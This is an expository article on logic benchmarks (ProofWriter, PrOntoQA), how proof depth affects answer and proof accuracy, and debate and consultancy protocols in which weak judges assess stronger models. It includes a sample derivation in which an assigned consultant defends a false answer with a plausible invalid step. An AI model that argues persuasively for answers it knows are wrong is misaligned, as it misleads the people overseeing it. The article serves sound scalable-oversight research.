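# Judge accuracy and proof depth in generated deduction tasks

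## Proof depth, judges, debate and consultancy

A generated deduction task is a logic problem that a computer program writes. The program generates a few facts and rules, derives a conclusion from them, and turns the result into simple English sentences followed by a question. Because the program builds the proof, an experimenter can set the number of inference steps between the facts and the answer. Researchers use these problems to measure how well large language models reason and, more recently, how well a weaker model can judge the arguments of stronger ones. Two widely used collections are ProofWriter, which Tafjord and colleagues published in 2021, and PrOntoQA, which Saparov and He introduced in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022).

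The following problem has the form of a PrOntoQA item, with invented creatures in place of real animals:

> Every lempus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is a rompus. No yumpus is spotted. Every rompus is spotted. Nell is a lempus. True or false: Nell is spotted.

The answer is "true", and it takes three steps to reach:

1. Nell is a lempus, and every lempus is a tumpus, so Nell is a tumpus.
2. Nell is a tumpus, and every tumpus is a rompus, so Nell is a rompus.
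3. Nell is a rompus, and every rompus is spotted, so Nell is spotted.

Each step applies one rule to one fact, an inference called modus ponens. Each application is a hop, so this is a three-hop problem. The sentence about yumpuses is a distractor, a sentence that the proof does not need and that can mislead a reasoner. It also prevents a shortcut. Without it, "spotted" would occur in only one rule, with no negation, and a reader could answer "true" without knowing anything about Nell. When Saparov and He left such sentences out, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, got nearly every label right, which they attributed to this shortcut. Some distractors give the model more to read but leave the shortcut available. For example, a sample problem in *How to think step-by-step* (2024) asks whether Max is happy, and its distractor relates jompuses to lorpuses, two kinds that occur nowhere else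 in the text.

A model with the task of defending "false" could write this about Nell:

1. Nell is a lempus, and every lempus is a tumpus, so Nell is a tumpus.
2. Nell is a tumpus, and every tumpus is a yumpus, so Nell is a yumpus.
3. Nell is a yumpus, and no yumpus is spotted, so Nell is not spotted.

The middle step is wrong because nothing in the problem implies that a tumpus is a yumpus. The first step is sound, and the last follows correctly from the middle one, using a sentence from the problem. The two derivations are hard to tell apart on the surface.

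### Depth, length and accuracy

Proof depth is the number of inference steps on the longest path from the premises to the conclusion, here three. Proof length is the total number of steps. The two are equal in a single chain like this one but differ when a proof branches. Suppose instead that a creature is spotted if and only if it is both a rompus and a vumpus, and that every lempus is a vumpus. The proof then needs a fourth step, from lempus to vumpus, which makes its length four. Its depth is still three because the longest path still runs from lempus through tumpus and rompus to "spotted".

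Label accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer (true or false, and in some datasets unknown) is right. Proof accuracy is the share on which the stated derivation is right, but studies use different criteria for this. For example, a model may write that Nell is a lempus, therefore a rompus, therefore spotted. This derivation is wrong under Saparov and He's strict measure because it skips a step, but right under a looser one. Another of their measures allows a step that combines two rules into "every lempus is a rompus" before applying the result to Nell. A model can also reach the right label through a wrong proof. It may wrongly infer that "Nell is a yumpus", then misread the distractor as "every yumpus is spotted", and so correctly answer "true".

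Guessing alone earns half marks on a true/false question. PrOntoQA's program in effect tosses a fair coin to decide whether the right answer will be "true" or "false", so over many questions each is right half the time. Let a guesser answer "true" with probability *g* without looking at the facts. The guesser is right on a share *g* of the questions whose answer is "true" and on a share 1 − *g* of the others:

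½ · *g* + ½ · (1 − *g*) = ½

When "true" and "false" are equally common labels, guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%, however often the guesser answers "true". If a model works out a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so an accuracy of 60% corresponds to working out only 20% of the answers. Small differences near 50% mean little, because with 400 questions, the number Saparov and He used per condition, a pure guesser scores between about 45% and 55% in 95% of tests. With three equally common labels, the chance level is one third. Guessing labels doesn't raise proof accuracy in the same way, since a bare guess comes with no derivation.

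### What the judge sees

The judge is the model or person who gives the verdict, and is usually weaker than the models that argue. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem of supervising experts who have access to the truth but may not report it, when the supervisor cannot tell a true answer from one that only seems true. Work on this problem is called scalable oversight. In a deduction task, a stronger model gives the judge a derivation, and the judge has to find out whether every step holds. In the Nell example, a reader can look up each rule among five sentences. With twenty steps and a page of rules, a judge who could not have found the proof alone may also miss the one invalid step.

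*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares several protocols, which are fixed procedures for reaching a verdict. Five apply to Nell's problem, and in each the judge can read the facts and the question.

In direct judging, the judge sees the problem and the two possible answers but no argument from a stronger model. This measures the judge's unaided accuracy, which a protocol that adds stronger models should exceed to be worth using.

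In assigned consultancy, one stronger model, the consultant, argues for an answer the experimenter picked. Suppose the assigned answer is "false". The judge reads the false derivation and can ask where the problem states that every tumpus is a yumpus. The consultant is told to persuade, so it may well change the subject. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides, knowing that the consultant could have been assigned either answer. The judge never sees the consultant's private reasoning.

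In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. A model that solves the problem argues for "true" and presents the sound derivation, while a model that took the wrong turn at "tumpus" mistakenly presents the false one. The transcript looks much the same as in assigned consultancy, but its argument is right more often, provided the consultant is competent. Open consultancy is also the more familiar situation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge.

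In assigned debate, two models stronger than the judge argue for opposite answers, over three rounds by default in the study by Kenton and colleagues. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge now has both derivations, which agree up to "Nell is a tumpus" and differ at the next line, so the judge knows where to look. In the second round, the debater for "true" can add that no sentence supports the other debater's move to "yumpus".

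In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it would have given by itself, and its opponent defends the other. The judge reads the same kind of transcript as in assigned debate, and Kenton and colleagues relabelled their existing debates instead of running new ones. Relabelling let them separate the debates in which the protagonist chose the wrong answer and see whether the judge noticed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the second model agree with the first, so the judge might hear no opposition on a problem as easy as Nell's.

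### Why assigned consultancy is hard on the judge

Consultancy began as a comparison for debate. Michael and colleagues had human judges answer questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read, with arguments from people who could. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which a single consultant had an even chance of defending the wrong answer. Consultancy was meant as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs. If the raters cannot tell true from false, training rewards whatever sounds true. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same baseline with model judges. It ran each consultancy once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, then averaged the two accuracies.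 This average fell as the consultants became more persuasive.

The even split makes the judge's task a demanding one, and a little algebra shows why. Let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, and *b* the probability that the judge accepts it when it is wrong. Under random assignment

accuracy = ½ · *a* + ½ · (1 − *b*) = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2

In assigned consultancy, a judge who always trusts the consultant has *a* = *b* = 1 and scores 50%, the same as guessing. Scoring higher requires telling good arguments from bad. In open consultancy, where the consultant is right on a share *p* of the questions, the formula becomes *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *b*). With *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.9, the judge scores 65% in assigned consultancy and 85% in open consultancy, despite being equally able to spot a bad proof in both. Always trusting the open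 consultant would score 90%. Real judges may do somewhat worse than this against a mistaken open consultant if, as Kenton and colleagues suspect, the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder than average.

Assigned consultancy is hard on the judge, so debate only has to beat a low score. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes it a weak baseline. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) recommends replacing it with the open version, and proposes also training the consultant to be as convincing as possible. In a reply to that post, one of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments defended the even split between right and wrong answers, arguing that if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything, and the comparison then reveals little about the protocol. Elasky and colleagues still favor open consultancy, because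 requiring a consultant to argue for an answer it would not endorse can make the baseline artificially weak. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) see a use for random assignment, since it yields as many wrong arguments to study as right ones. However, it cannot capture the bias that may arise when people know which answer a usually reliable model actually gave.

Assigned consultancy isolates the judge's ability to tell correct arguments from wrong ones, while open consultancy is closer to what a user would get. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer and will probably choose wrongly more often as proofs get deeper, so a fall in accuracy may come from the consultant as much as from the judge. Random assignment keeps the share of wrong arguments at one half at every depth.

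Debate's advantage is therefore relative to a stated alternative. It is judge accuracy under debate minus judge accuracy under that alternative on the same questions. If debate brought the judge in the numerical example to 75% accuracy, its advantage would be +10 percentage points relative to assigned consultancy and −10 relative to open consultancy.

### What generated problems offer and what they omit

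The labels in a generated task are certain because they come from the proof, not from an annotator's opinion. Labels in ordinary question sets are less certain. When Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates that their strongest judge had got wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, they found the question ambiguous in six. Proof depth is also adjustable. Adding one rule between "rompus" and "spotted" would turn Nell's problem into a four-hop problem and leave almost everything else unchanged. Invented categories such as "lempus" also prevent a model from relying on remembered facts. With real animals, a model can go straight from "cat" to "vertebrate" from memory, and the number of hops then overstates the reasoning it has to do.

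The judge is also weak in a useful way. Judges in the story experiments failed because they didn't have the text. In the deduction tasks, judges have every fact and differ from the debaters only in unaided ability, a difference called the capability gap.

The original PrOntoQA leaves out much of the difficulty of real arguments. It uses only modus ponens, in short sentences, with few choices at each step, and Saparov and He note that mathematical proofs branch far more. Its premises are complete and beyond dispute, none of its words are vague, and a patient judge could settle every case by looking up sentences, which is seldom possible in arguments about medicine or policy.

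### Depth and the number of rounds

Proof depth is a property of the problem and is separate from the number of debate rounds, which the protocol sets. Nell's problem has three hops and a standard debate has three rounds only by coincidence. A debater can give a whole derivation in one speech, and a debate can spend three rounds on a single disputed step. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates and consultancies from three turns to one, and Elasky and colleagues measured no change when they removed the rebuttals. Neither result is evidence about what happens when proofs get deeper. Depth can affect the number of rounds needed when turns have a word limit. Kenton and colleagues allowed 150 words a turn, which is enough for roughly ten hops at about fifteen words a step, as in the derivations above. A debater with a longer proof must compress it, leave steps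 out or spread it over several rounds.

### Two questions

A depth curve shows how accuracy falls as proofs get deeper, with everything else held as constant as the dataset allows. Such curves exist for models that answer alone.

The other question is whether judge accuracy under debate improves or worsens relative to consultancy and direct judging as proof depth increases. A full answer would require measuring accuracy at each depth for each protocol on the same problems, and no published study appears to do this. The available evidence comes from experiments that pool all depths or vary difficulty in some other way, so any conclusions about depth are inferences.

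## ProofWriter: correct answers and faulty proofs at depths 0 to 5

Some of the earliest measurements of accuracy by proof depth come from RuleTaker, a dataset that Clark, Tafjord and Richardson introduced in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020) to test whether language models could correctly answer "true" or "false". In *ProofWriter* (2020), Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark fixed some inconsistencies in the dataset, added a version with the answer "unknown", and trained a model to write proofs as well as answers. These models are long out of date, but their scores show how far answer accuracy and proof accuracy can diverge as depth increases.

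### The problems

The program draws between 1 and 16 facts and between 1 and 9 rules at random. They describe people with attributes or animals that chase, eat and visit one another. One problem has twenty sentences and asks whether it is true that the lion is not nice. It is, and the proof takes five steps:

1. The tiger chases the lion, and anything that chases the lion is big, so the tiger is big.
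2. Anything big visits the dog, so the tiger visits the dog.
3. Anything that chases the lion and visits the dog also chases the dog, so the tiger chases the dog.
4. Anything that chases the dog is not red, so the tiger is not red.
5. The lion visits the tiger, and if the tiger is not red then anything that visits it is not nice, so the lion is not nice.

The proof uses seven of the twenty sentences, and the other thirteen are distractors. Steps 3 and 5 each combine two facts, but one fact in each pair is given in the problem, so the proof is five steps long as well as five deep. ProofWriter proofs rarely branch in a way that makes them longer than they are deep. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) reports an audit of 300 depth-5 questions in which the smallest proof averaged 5.05 steps, of which 4.74 occur in every possible proof. Depth labels are less trustworthy in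 FLD×2, another generated collection, where a depth-5 question has only about two steps that every proof must include.

The dataset has two versions. In the closed-world version, any statement that the facts and rules do not prove counts as false. In the open-world version, a statement is "unknown" if neither it nor its negation has a proof. Each version comes in five sets of about 100,000 questions, named D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5 after the greatest proof depth among their questions. The test portion of D5 has about 2,000 provable questions at each depth, from 0 (the problem already states the answer) to 5, and another 8,000 questions without a proof.

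D5 suits depth curves because the program takes questions of every depth from the same collections of facts and rules, so a depth-5 question comes with no more text than a depth-1 question. The closed-world labels are also close to half "true" and half "false" at every depth, according to *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026).

### Answers and proofs by depth

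*PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three parts. The first answers the question, the second picks the sentences that belong in the proof, and the third draws the links between them. ProofWriter is a model as well as a dataset, and the basic version of the model writes its answer first, then the whole proof all at once. Neither system has to finish a proof before it answers.

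A proof gets credit only if its sentences and links exactly match one of the correct proofs, so a proof with a single missing or extra sentence gets none. Other studies use more lenient criteria. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), for example, a derivation can contain a valid proof path even if some of its other steps are wrong or unnecessary.

The table gives the results, in percent, for both systems after training on D5. The columns headed "predicted" are explained below.

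| Depth | PRover answers | ProofWriter answers | PRover proofs | Predicted | ProofWriter proofs | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | – | 99.6 | – |
| 1 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 84.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 94.4 | 96.2 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 72.4 | 75.1 | 91.0 | 94.9 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 65.1 | 69.9 | 86.4 | 93.7 |

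PRover's answer accuracy is flat from depth 0 to depth 5, but its proofs fail more than a third of the time at depth 5. Label accuracy alone therefore doesn't show the effect of depth on its proofs.

### Do errors compound?

If each step of a proof is right with the same probability *r*, independently of the other steps, a proof with *d* steps is right with probability *r*^*d*. The predicted columns use this simple model, with *r* set to each system's accuracy at depth 1. PRover's accuracy stays close to the prediction up to depth 3 and then falls below it. At depth 5, ProofWriter's error rate is 13.6%, about twice the predicted 6.3%.

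These depth labels blur the comparison a little because they also cover questions without a proof, which the dataset assigns to the depth at which the search for one fails. Tafjord and colleagues separate out these questions in a second test, where the gap is wider. The accuracy of ProofWriter's closed-world proofs falls from 99.6% at depth 1 to 89.3% at depth 5, whereas independent errors at a constant rate per level would leave 98.0%. The proportional drop grows with each level, as dividing the accuracy at each depth by the accuracy at the previous depth gives 98.7%, 97.5%, 97.2% and 95.9%.

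Several obvious explanations fail. The text does not get longer with depth, deep examples are not scarce in D5, and extra branches add only 0.05 steps to the average depth-5 proof. A mixture of easy and hard problems would make accuracy higher than the average per-step accuracy predicts, not lower. For example, if per-step accuracy *r* is 1 for half of the problems and 0.9 for the rest, its average is 0.95. The true accuracy at five steps is then (1 + 0.9⁵)/2, or 79.5%, while 0.95⁵ predicts 77.4%.

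More probably, the later steps are harder than the one step in a depth-1 proof, which uses only sentences given in the problem. In the lion proof, every step after the first relies on a conclusion that the problem doesn't state, and the model has to keep track of it while choosing among twenty sentences. There is also more to get right per step. PRover's notation links facts to rules and rules to one another. The five steps of the lion proof need seven of these links, and exact matching requires all seven.

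Errors within a proof also tend to occur together. Saha and colleagues report that PRover gets six out of seven links right in an average depth-5 proof. If it missed each link independently one time in seven, only about 34% of these proofs would be perfect. But 65% are, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of proofs with several wrong links each. When PRover picked the wrong sentences at depth 5, its only mistake was leaving some out in 42% of cases and adding extra ones in 25%.

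### One step at a time

Tafjord and colleagues also built an iterative version of ProofWriter, in which the model only has to make single-step inferences. It derives one new fact with one rule, adds that fact to the problem, and repeats until nothing new follows. Then it looks for the question among the derived facts and assembles the proof from the steps that led there.

The iterative version trained only on problems from the sets D0 to D3. An all-at-once version trained on D5 does slightly better on closed-world proofs at depth 5, with 89.3% against 87.8%. The iterative version does better when the all-at-once version's training also stops at depth 3. The next table shows closed-world results for that comparison, in percent.

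| Depth | Answers, all-at-once | Answers, iterative | Proofs, all-at-once | Proofs, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 98.9 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

The all-at-once model's accuracy collapses within two levels. Compounding errors cannot explain the drop, because the same model gets 99.7% of proofs right at depth 1. It had learned to write proofs only of the sizes it had seen in training. For the iterative model, a deeper problem only means more rounds of the same task. However, it derives every fact it can, relevant or not, and each new fact lengthens the problem text, bringing it closer to the model's input limit.

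The iterative version departs from the compounding rule in the opposite direction. Its closed-world proofs are 95.4% correct at depth 1, which would compound to 79.0% at depth 5, but the actual figure is 87.8%. One reason may be that its depth-1 score is a poor estimate of *r*, because it gets 99.8% of the answers right at that depth, so most of its faulty proofs there still reach the right conclusion. Its open-world proofs stay above the compounding prediction up to depth 4 (96.5% against 91.5%) but fall below it at depth 5 (86.4% against 89.5%). Accuracy at depth 1 is therefore an unreliable guide to accuracy at depth 5, even in a dataset this uniform.

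An answer curve can also mislead when a model is trained only on shallow questions. Clark and colleagues trained one model only on questions whose answers the problem states outright. It scored 11.2% on depth-5 questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it had learned to treat every unstated fact as false. If the rules imply that the tiger is big but the problem doesn't state it, such a model would wrongly reject "the tiger is big" and accept "the tiger is not big".

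### Checking the steps separately

In an all-at-once proof, the model writes the whole proof after its answer, and it may not make the same inferences if asked for them individually. Tafjord and colleagues tested this by turning each step of a proof into a separate question. If a proof claimed that two facts and a rule led to a conclusion, they gave the model only those sentences and asked whether the conclusion was true.

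After training to depth 5, nearly all of the model's correct proofs passed verification. After training to depth 3, the model wrote a correct proof for 27.4% of the closed-world questions at depth 5, but only 13.8% had a proof that was both correct and verified. The model therefore failed to confirm at least one of its own steps in about half of its correct proofs. These proofs still count as correct because scoring is based on the cited sentences and the links between them. A failed check usually means that the model misstated an intermediate conclusion, so a proof with full marks may contain a false statement.

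Much newer models show a similar pattern. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found that models often write proofs with local errors that they recognize and reject when they see the same inference in isolation. Even the strongest models they tested did this. This is some evidence that checking a step can be easier than writing it in context. Later experiments on finished proofs address that question directly.

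### What a judge can infer from a right answer

The sharpest contrast between answers and proofs comes from a smaller version of the all-at-once model, with 770 million parameters instead of 11 billion. After training to depth 3, it answered 92.3% of the closed-world depth-5 questions correctly but gave correct proofs for 12.4%, so 87% of its correct answers came with a faulty proof. The larger model answered fewer questions correctly (72.9%) but proved more (27.4%), so choosing between the two by answer accuracy would favor the one with worse proofs.

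Clark and colleagues found a related weakness using only a model's answers. They took questions that the model had correctly answered "true" and deleted one sentence on which every proof depended, so that the right answer became "false". The model changed its answer 81% of the time. In the remaining 19% it still answered "true", which suggests that its original answer did not depend on the full derivation.

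A faulty proof is also weak evidence that an answer is wrong. At depth 5, ProofWriter with full training gets 13.6% of its proofs wrong but only 0.7% of its answers, so about 95% of its faulty proofs accompany a correct answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a faulty proof would mostly be rejecting correct answers.

This matters in assigned consultancy, where half of the arguments defend a wrong answer. An argument for a wrong answer must contain a fault, since the premises do not support its conclusion. Let *f* be the share of arguments for right answers that also contain one. A judge who finds a fault can then conclude that the answer is wrong with probability

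½ / (½ + ½ · *f*) = 1/(1 + *f*)

With ProofWriter's proof errors from the first table, *f* rises from 1.3% at depth 1 to 13.6% at depth 5, and the probability falls from 99% to 88%. With the smaller model's error rate of 87.6%, the probability is 53%, barely above chance. The calculation assumes a judge who finds every fault, and it counts any departure from the exact proof as a fault, including harmless additions. Even so, it shows that such a judge becomes less useful as proofs get deeper when the advocate is honest but careless.

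### Does the dataset still separate models?

Researchers still use ProofWriter as a benchmark, including in *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), on translating problems into formal logic, and *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026), on the collapse of logical reasoning in complex problems. However, nobody appears to have published ProofWriter scores by depth for the strongest recent models, so we can only infer whether the curves above still hold for them.

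In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, rewarding steps that pass a formal check. They trained on a different dataset, ProverQA, but answer accuracy on ProofWriter also rose, so the original models still had room to improve. Training on ProofWriter itself removes most of the difficulty of predicting its labels. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) reports 98.6% accuracy from a specialized model trained on 5,000 examples. This is comparable to results from 2020 and, like them, provides no information about the proofs.

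For the strongest models, the evidence comes from similar datasets. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), most of the tested models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, decline sharply only after depth 10, which is twice the maximum depth of ProofWriter's questions. The *JustLogic* (2025) benchmark varies the form of argument as well as the size of the proof, and it includes a harder test. GPT-5.5 still scores 84% on the benchmark's large proofs, while OpenAI's older o1-mini does no better than models without reasoning training once proofs reach medium size.

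Arkoudas and Batzoglou define ceiling saturation as the best two or three models scoring around 95% or more on a benchmark, and discriminative saturation as most models scoring above 90%. ProofWriter's labels have probably reached ceiling saturation for recent reasoning models, but it is unclear whether they have reached discriminative saturation without comparable scores for weaker models. The dataset's proofs may separate models better than its labels do, but its variety is limited. Juran and colleagues found that the unavoidable steps of its depth-5 questions use only 42 different combinations of rule types. Showing a decline in the best models' accuracy with depth requires longer chains than ProofWriter's questions contain.

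## PrOntoQA: accuracy at one, three and five hops

PrOntoQA's program starts from the number of hops the experimenter wants and builds a problem around a proof of that size, unlike ProofWriter's. In September 2022, Saparov and He used it to test OpenAI's language models, which wrote out their reasoning before answering. The best of them, text-davinci-002, did well on three-hop problems but failed on nearly half of the hardest five-hop problems. Those scores are out of date, since even small models of 2026 get almost every question right. The error analysis is still useful because it separates the ability to make valid inferences from the ability to choose useful ones, which a depth curve mixes together.

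### How the program builds a problem

The program first generates an ontology, a single chain of 3 to 10 kinds of creature in which each kind belongs to a wider one. A kind may have a property, such as "spotted". The program then places a named individual at a random point on the chain and moves upward, applying one rule per hop, for the required number of hops. The question is about the kind or property the program reaches last.

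A fixed grammar turns every link of the chain into a sentence like "Every lempus is a tumpus" and every hop into a line of the worked answer. The grammar is simple enough that a program can translate a model's derivation back into logic and check it line by line. The distractor sentence gives the opposite property to a kind outside the chain, as the yumpus sentence does in Nell's problem.

The chain often continues past the end of the proof. Suppose Nell's problem also contained the rule "Every rompus is a gorpus". The proof would stay the same, but a reasoner who had reached "Nell is a rompus" would have two possible next steps, only one of which answers the question.

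Saparov and He varied the number of hops (one, three or five), the order of the sentences and the names of the kinds. In bottom-up order, the rules appear in the order the proof uses them, and in top-down order they appear in reverse. A "fictional" ontology uses invented names. A "true" one uses real names in a correct hierarchy, and a "false" one arranges real names at random, which produces statements like "All mammals are cats".

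These settings give 18 combinations, and text-davinci-002 answered 400 questions in each. Another 30 experiments covered five smaller or earlier models, for a total of 48. Every prompt contained eight solved problems from the same generator, followed by the problem to solve.

### What text-davinci-002 could do

On problems with invented names, five hops and top-down order, 54.5% of the model's derivations were correct by the most lenient measure, which accepts skipped steps and combined rules. The model was still solving about half of these problems, although Saparov and He describe the result as chance, a description that fits accuracy on labels better than accuracy on derivations. None of the five other models did better than chance.

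Sentence order affected accuracy more as the number of hops grew. Both orders contain the same sentences and need the same proof, so the number of inferences cannot explain the difference in accuracy. The next rule the model needs comes later in the text in bottom-up order, but in top-down order the model has to go back for it, which suggests that finding the rule is part of the difficulty.

With true ontologies, accuracy was much higher and did not drop between three and five hops, which Saparov and He attribute to the model skipping hops from memory. False ontologies were only slightly harder than fictional ones.

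### Kinds of steps

Saparov and He classify each step of a derivation by whether it is valid, whether it is atomic and whether it is misleading. A step is strictly valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps by modus ponens alone. It is broadly valid if it also requires combining two general rules into a third, and invalid if it does not follow at all. A step is atomic if it takes a single application of a rule. It is misleading if it starts from lines of the correct proof but reaches a conclusion outside it. The table gives examples from Nell's problem with the extra rule about gorpuses.

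| Derivation so far | Next line | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Nell is a tumpus. Every tumpus is a rompus. | Nell is a rompus. | Strictly valid, atomic, correct |
| Nell is a rompus. Every rompus is a gorpus. | Nell is a gorpus. | Strictly valid, atomic, misleading |
| Nell is a lempus. | Nell is a rompus. | Strictly valid, non-atomic, correct |
| Nell is a lempus. | Every lempus is a rompus. | Broadly valid, non-atomic |
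| Nell is a tumpus. | Every tumpus is a lempus. | Invalid |

Quoting a rule from the problem counts as its own step, so a model that leaves out the quotation has written a non-atomic step. This makes the strict measure of proof accuracy hard to satisfy, and across the 48 experiments it correlated poorly with label accuracy. The most lenient measure correlated best. Saparov and He conclude that label accuracy is a reasonable measure of reasoning on this task, though it was not for the ProofWriter models. One likely reason for the difference is that those models wrote the answer before the proof, while text-davinci-002 wrote its derivation first.

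### Where the proofs went wrong

In the five-hop experiments with invented names, about 93% of the steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid. At first sight, there are enough invalid steps to explain the failures. A worked five-hop answer has 11 lines, including the quoted rules. If each line had an independent 5.9% chance of being invalid, 51% of derivations would have no invalid lines, close to the 54.5% that were right in top-down order.

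However, when Saparov and He looked for the first line in each failed derivation that was not a strictly valid, atomic and correct step, they seldom found an invalid step. By far the most common was a valid step in the wrong direction.

In one PrOntoQA example, the question is whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. The correct proof runs from zumpus through tumpus, wumpus and impus to dumpus, and dumpuses are not hot. The model correctly derived "Alex is a dumpus", but then applied the rule "Dumpuses are vumpuses" instead of the rule about heat. Two hops later it reached the end of the chain, where no rule applied, and generated a rule that it had not been given, "Numpuses are jompuses". This returned the proof to the bottom of the chain. The model then derived "zumpus" a second time, concluded that Alex is feisty, and answered "True".

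The derivation has 21 lines. The model leaves the correct proof at line 10, but the misleading step is true and follows from the problem, so a judge checking the lines in order would not object until line 14, where the model invents a rule. Later experiments on planted errors in PrOntoQA derivations test how well models find errors like the one in line 14.

In smaller models, the first error was more often an invalid inference or a skipped step. Larger models made these mistakes less often, so their main source of error was taking a wrong turn. Text-davinci-002 sometimes recovered, but the more steps it took away from the correct proof, the less likely it was to return.

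Two attempts to improve the model's search made no measurable difference. In the first, the model wrote 40 derivations for each question, and the final answer was the derivation with the highest combined probability across the samples. This produced valid proofs for 56% of the questions. In the second, the eight solved problems in the prompt included wrong turns followed by recoveries, and 55% of the proofs were valid. Each test used only 100 questions, so an improvement of several points could have gone unnoticed. Repeated sampling may not have helped because the model could give a wrong derivation a higher average probability than a correct one. It did so in one case where the wrong derivation ended with "Rompuses are not angry", although the only such rule in the problem was about dumpuses.

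### Why depth measures search as well as inference

At each hop, the model must choose a useful rule and apply it correctly. If *s* is the probability of a good choice and *v* is the probability of a correct application, the per-step accuracy *r* in the earlier compounding model is *s* · *v*. An accuracy of 54.5% at five hops corresponds to an *r* of about 0.89. The depth curve cannot show whether the error rate of about 11% per hop comes from bad choices or incorrect applications. The analysis of first errors suggests that, for text-davinci-002, it came mostly from bad choices.

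A judge checking a finished derivation does not have to choose the next rule, because the derivation already contains that choice. Extra depth may therefore add less difficulty for a judge than for a solver, though the judge still has to verify more lines.

Problems with the same number of hops can also require different amounts of search. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* measures search by lookahead, the number of steps a reasoner must search ahead to identify the correct next step. If only one rule applies at the start, the lookahead is 1, however far away the goal is. In the study's hardest training problems, a false chain as long as the correct one starts from the same point, so the reasoner may have to follow both to the end.

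Choosing the next step is much easier in the original PrOntoQA than in a dataset with long chains of rules that don't lead to the answer. At each kind, the reasoner can move up the chain or state a property, and it is easy to tell from the question which property matters. Extra hops add more of these choices without making any one of them harder, so a five-hop score on PrOntoQA is a poor guide to five-hop scores on a dataset with long misleading chains.

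### Distractors and the 2024 follow-up

McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Steamroller Problems*, tested models from December 2023 on new PrOntoQA questions. In a preliminary experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 only the problem and the question, with no solved examples and no instruction to reason. The table shows the percentage of correct labels, with 100 questions per entry.

| Model and ontology | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
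|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, true | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5, fictional | 91 | 95 | 90 | 87 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5, false | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 | 73 |
| GPT-4, false | 96 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5, false, with distractors | 53 | 52 | 41 | – | – |
| GPT-4, false, with distractors | 94 | 85 | 71 | – | – |

Without distractors, accuracy hardly changes between one and five hops. McGinness and Baumgartner attribute this to a shortcut that lets a model get the label by counting how often "not" appears in the problem. With distractors, GPT-4's accuracy falls 23 percentage points between one and three hops, far more than random variation would produce in samples of this size. GPT-3.5 already scores no better than chance at one hop, so its scores can't be used to measure the effect of depth.

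Besides blocking the shortcut, the distractors add forks and make the text longer. In one sample problem, every sheep is both a feline and a mammal, every feline is both a snake and a carnivore, and Alex is both a vertebrate and a sheep. At three hops, distractors increase the average prompt from 42 to 124 tokens, the word fragments that models read. The experiment does not separate these effects, and it has no results with distractors beyond three hops.

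GPT-4's decline was also in immediate answers, since its replies averaged about two tokens. In their main experiment, McGinness and Baumgartner gave the models the same kind of question with instructions to reason. They report the average accuracy over one, two and three hops, and half the difference between the best and worst of the three. Doubling that half-difference gives the spread across hops. Without instructions, GPT-4 averaged 83% with a spread of 23 points. After one worked example of step-by-step reasoning, it averaged 94% with a spread of 8 points.

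The best prompt told GPT-4 to work backward from the question, first finding a rule that would answer it and then a rule that would establish the first rule's condition. GPT-4's average rose to 98.7%, with a spread of one point. Working backward leaves fewer choices to make in these problems, so the result fits the idea that search caused much of the decline. However, GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini-Pro scored 56% with the same prompt, which was lower than their scores after a single worked example. The scores may also be slightly too high, since McGinness and Baumgartner tried between two and ten prompts for each method and kept the most accurate.

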